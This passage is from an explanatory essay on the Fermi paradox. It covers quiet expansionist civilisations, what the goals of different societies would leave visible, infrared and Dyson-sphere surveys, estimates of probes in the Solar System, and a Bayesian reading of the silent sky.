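Civilisations could also spread widely but leave most of their territory unchanged. On this hypothesis, these quiet expansionists let life evolve there and step in only when a new civilisation might become a rival, and they might already be in the Solar System.

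Settlers could stay quiet without slowing down. A settler that collected a billionth of its star's light, about twice what falls on Earth, would have enough energy to launch the 500-tonne replicator every four hours. Collectors that small would be far too faint for us to detect around another star. But the settler would give up the rest of the starlight, and an agent with a linear goal would not do that indefinitely. Quiet expansion makes more sense for agents that want distant stars for security or information and already have enough energy. Lane's watchers and Ivliev's slowly copying probes would be quiet in this way.

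A small presence in each system might also help a huge civilisation stay united. A group that broke away could still become loud, unless a majority already present in every system stopped it.

One argument for the hypothesis is that it allows more observers like us, because quiet civilisations let many newcomers reach our stage in territory where loud ones would prevent them from arising. Under the self-indication assumption, which philosophers dispute, a hypothesis gains credibility in proportion to the number of observers like us that it predicts. The assumption would therefore favour quiet expansionists over both loud ones and a universe where civilisations are very rare.

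The hypothesis is hard to test if quiet expansionists change nothing. Hanson and colleagues suggest that if their territory looks slightly different, we could search for its edges, which would appear as long circular arcs across the sky. In that case, we could not infer how fast they expand from our failure to notice anything so far.

### What different goals would leave behind

The next table sets out what each kind of society should do if it acts consistently on its goals and can build reliable probes.

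| Society | Extent of settlement | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Linear goals | Every star within reach, until rivals stop it | Whole galaxies that give off little starlight and a great deal of waste heat |
| Satiable goals, with insurance | Tens to thousands of colonies, mostly near home | A small group of stars with unexplained infrared light |
| Compact and efficient | The home system and perhaps a few neighbours | One star with faint, unusually cool waste heat, or a small probe near us |
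| Waiting for a colder universe | A very large region, claimed early and left mostly unused | Ordinary stars, with machines that guard them |
| Wants security or information from distant stars | Possibly the whole Galaxy, very thinly | Small, inactive machines in the Solar System |

Only the first row predicts something astronomers could easily see from another galaxy. Even there, a linear agent might be hard to recognise if it stored matter for later use or collected energy from black holes and left the stars shining.

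### What searches have ruled out

Energy that a civilisation takes from starlight eventually leaves as heat. Collectors at about room temperature would glow most brightly in the infrared, at a wavelength of around ten micrometres. In a survey published in 2015, Wright and colleagues looked for this glow in about 100,000 galaxies observed by NASA's WISE satellite. None turned more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat, and only 50 had enough infrared light to be consistent with turning more than half of it into waste heat. Dust heated by young stars can also produce this infrared glow.

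A survey of 100,000 galaxies found no clear case of a civilisation using nearly all of its galaxy's starlight, so probably fewer than about three galaxies in 100,000 contain one. This is good evidence against linear agents that surround every star in their galaxy. It is much weaker evidence against civilisations that use less, because a galaxy could lose a tenth of its light to a civilisation, ten billion times the Sun's output, and still look like an ordinary dusty galaxy in such a survey.

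Other astronomers have looked for Dyson spheres, swarms of collectors that surround a single star. In 2024 Project Hephaistos, a Swedish-led search, reported seven candidates, all red dwarfs, among about five million stars. Astronomers soon found radio sources that appear very close to three of the seven in the sky, which suggests that dusty background galaxies produce at least some of the extra infrared light that made these stars candidates.

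Even a perfect search of five million stars could miss a satiable civilisation. Suppose the civilisation has 3,760 colonies, the number an earlier calculation gave for colonies with a 1% chance of survival, and each colony surrounds its star with collectors. If the civilisation is placed at random among the Galaxy's 100 billion stars, the search would include only 0.2 of its colonies on average. Because the colonies are close together, the search would most likely include none.

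Searches of the Solar System are much less complete. Wiley estimated how many self-replicating probes should be here now if civilisations are common. He assumed that the Galaxy has had between 100,000 and ten billion societies, counting colonies, that at least a tenth of them launched one to ten missions, and that each mission reached at least 1% of the stars. Multiplying these figures gives between 100 and 100 billion probes. He considered the result absurd and took it as a measure of how serious the Fermi paradox is.

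As Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues note, Robert Freitas pointed out in 1985 that the paradox depends on assuming we would have noticed such probes. A hundred billion would be hard to overlook if they were large or active, but we could easily overlook a hundred small, inactive ones. Surveys of the asteroid belt still miss many objects a hundred metres across, so they could easily have missed a 10 kg craft.

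Radio searches have covered an even smaller share of what they would need to search. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite a calculation that the effort so far is like looking for dolphins in the ocean by checking a small pool's worth of water. We can therefore be fairly confident that nearby galaxies are not full of civilisations that use all their starlight, but we can't be as confident that our own Galaxy has no small or quiet ones.

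### What the silence supports

The earlier example of inferring motives from an empty sky gave three possibilities equal starting probabilities. The example below starts with 50% for rare civilisations, 10% for common and satiated ones, and 40% for common ones with some linear goals. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of silence under that possibility, then scales the results to add up to 100%. All the numbers are illustrative.

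| Possibility | Before looking | Chance of silence so far | After silence so far | After a better search also finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations are rare | 50% | 100% | 83% | 91% |
| Common, and all satiated | 10% | 95% | 16% | 9% |
| Common, and some linear | 40% | 1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

As before, silence is evidence only against the linear case. Rarity starts out five times as likely as satiation and ends up 5.3 times as likely. Someone who began with the odds reversed would still think satiation far more likely than rarity. The last column assumes a search with an even chance of finding something if civilisations are common. If it finds nothing, the odds in favour of rarity roughly double. Finding one small settlement would distinguish rarity from satiation far better than finding another empty galaxy.

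Such a search would be difficult because, as Ćirković has emphasised, efficient civilisations are harder to detect than wasteful ones. Suppose an efficient civilisation does the same work as a wasteful one with a hundredth of the energy. It gives off a hundredth of the heat, so a telescope can detect it only a tenth as far away, within a thousandth of the volume. If the two kinds were equally common, a survey would find about 1,000 wasteful civilisations for every efficient one. Finding none is therefore much stronger evidence against wasteful civilisations than against efficient ones.

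The 1% chance of silence in the linear case may also be too low. We could not have evolved here if settlers had taken over Earth a billion years ago, so observers like us exist only in places that settlers have not transformed. If the linear civilisations are in distant galaxies and expand at nearly the speed of light, most such observers see an empty sky. Raising the chance of silence from 1% to 50% gives the linear case a probability of 25%, rare civilisations 63% and satiated ones 12%.

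The self-indication assumption would change the result much more. If the satiated case contains 1,000 times as many observers like us as the rare case, odds of 5.3 to 1 in favour of rarity become 190 to 1 in favour of satiation. That shift comes entirely from how one counts observers and doesn't depend on the results of any search of the sky.
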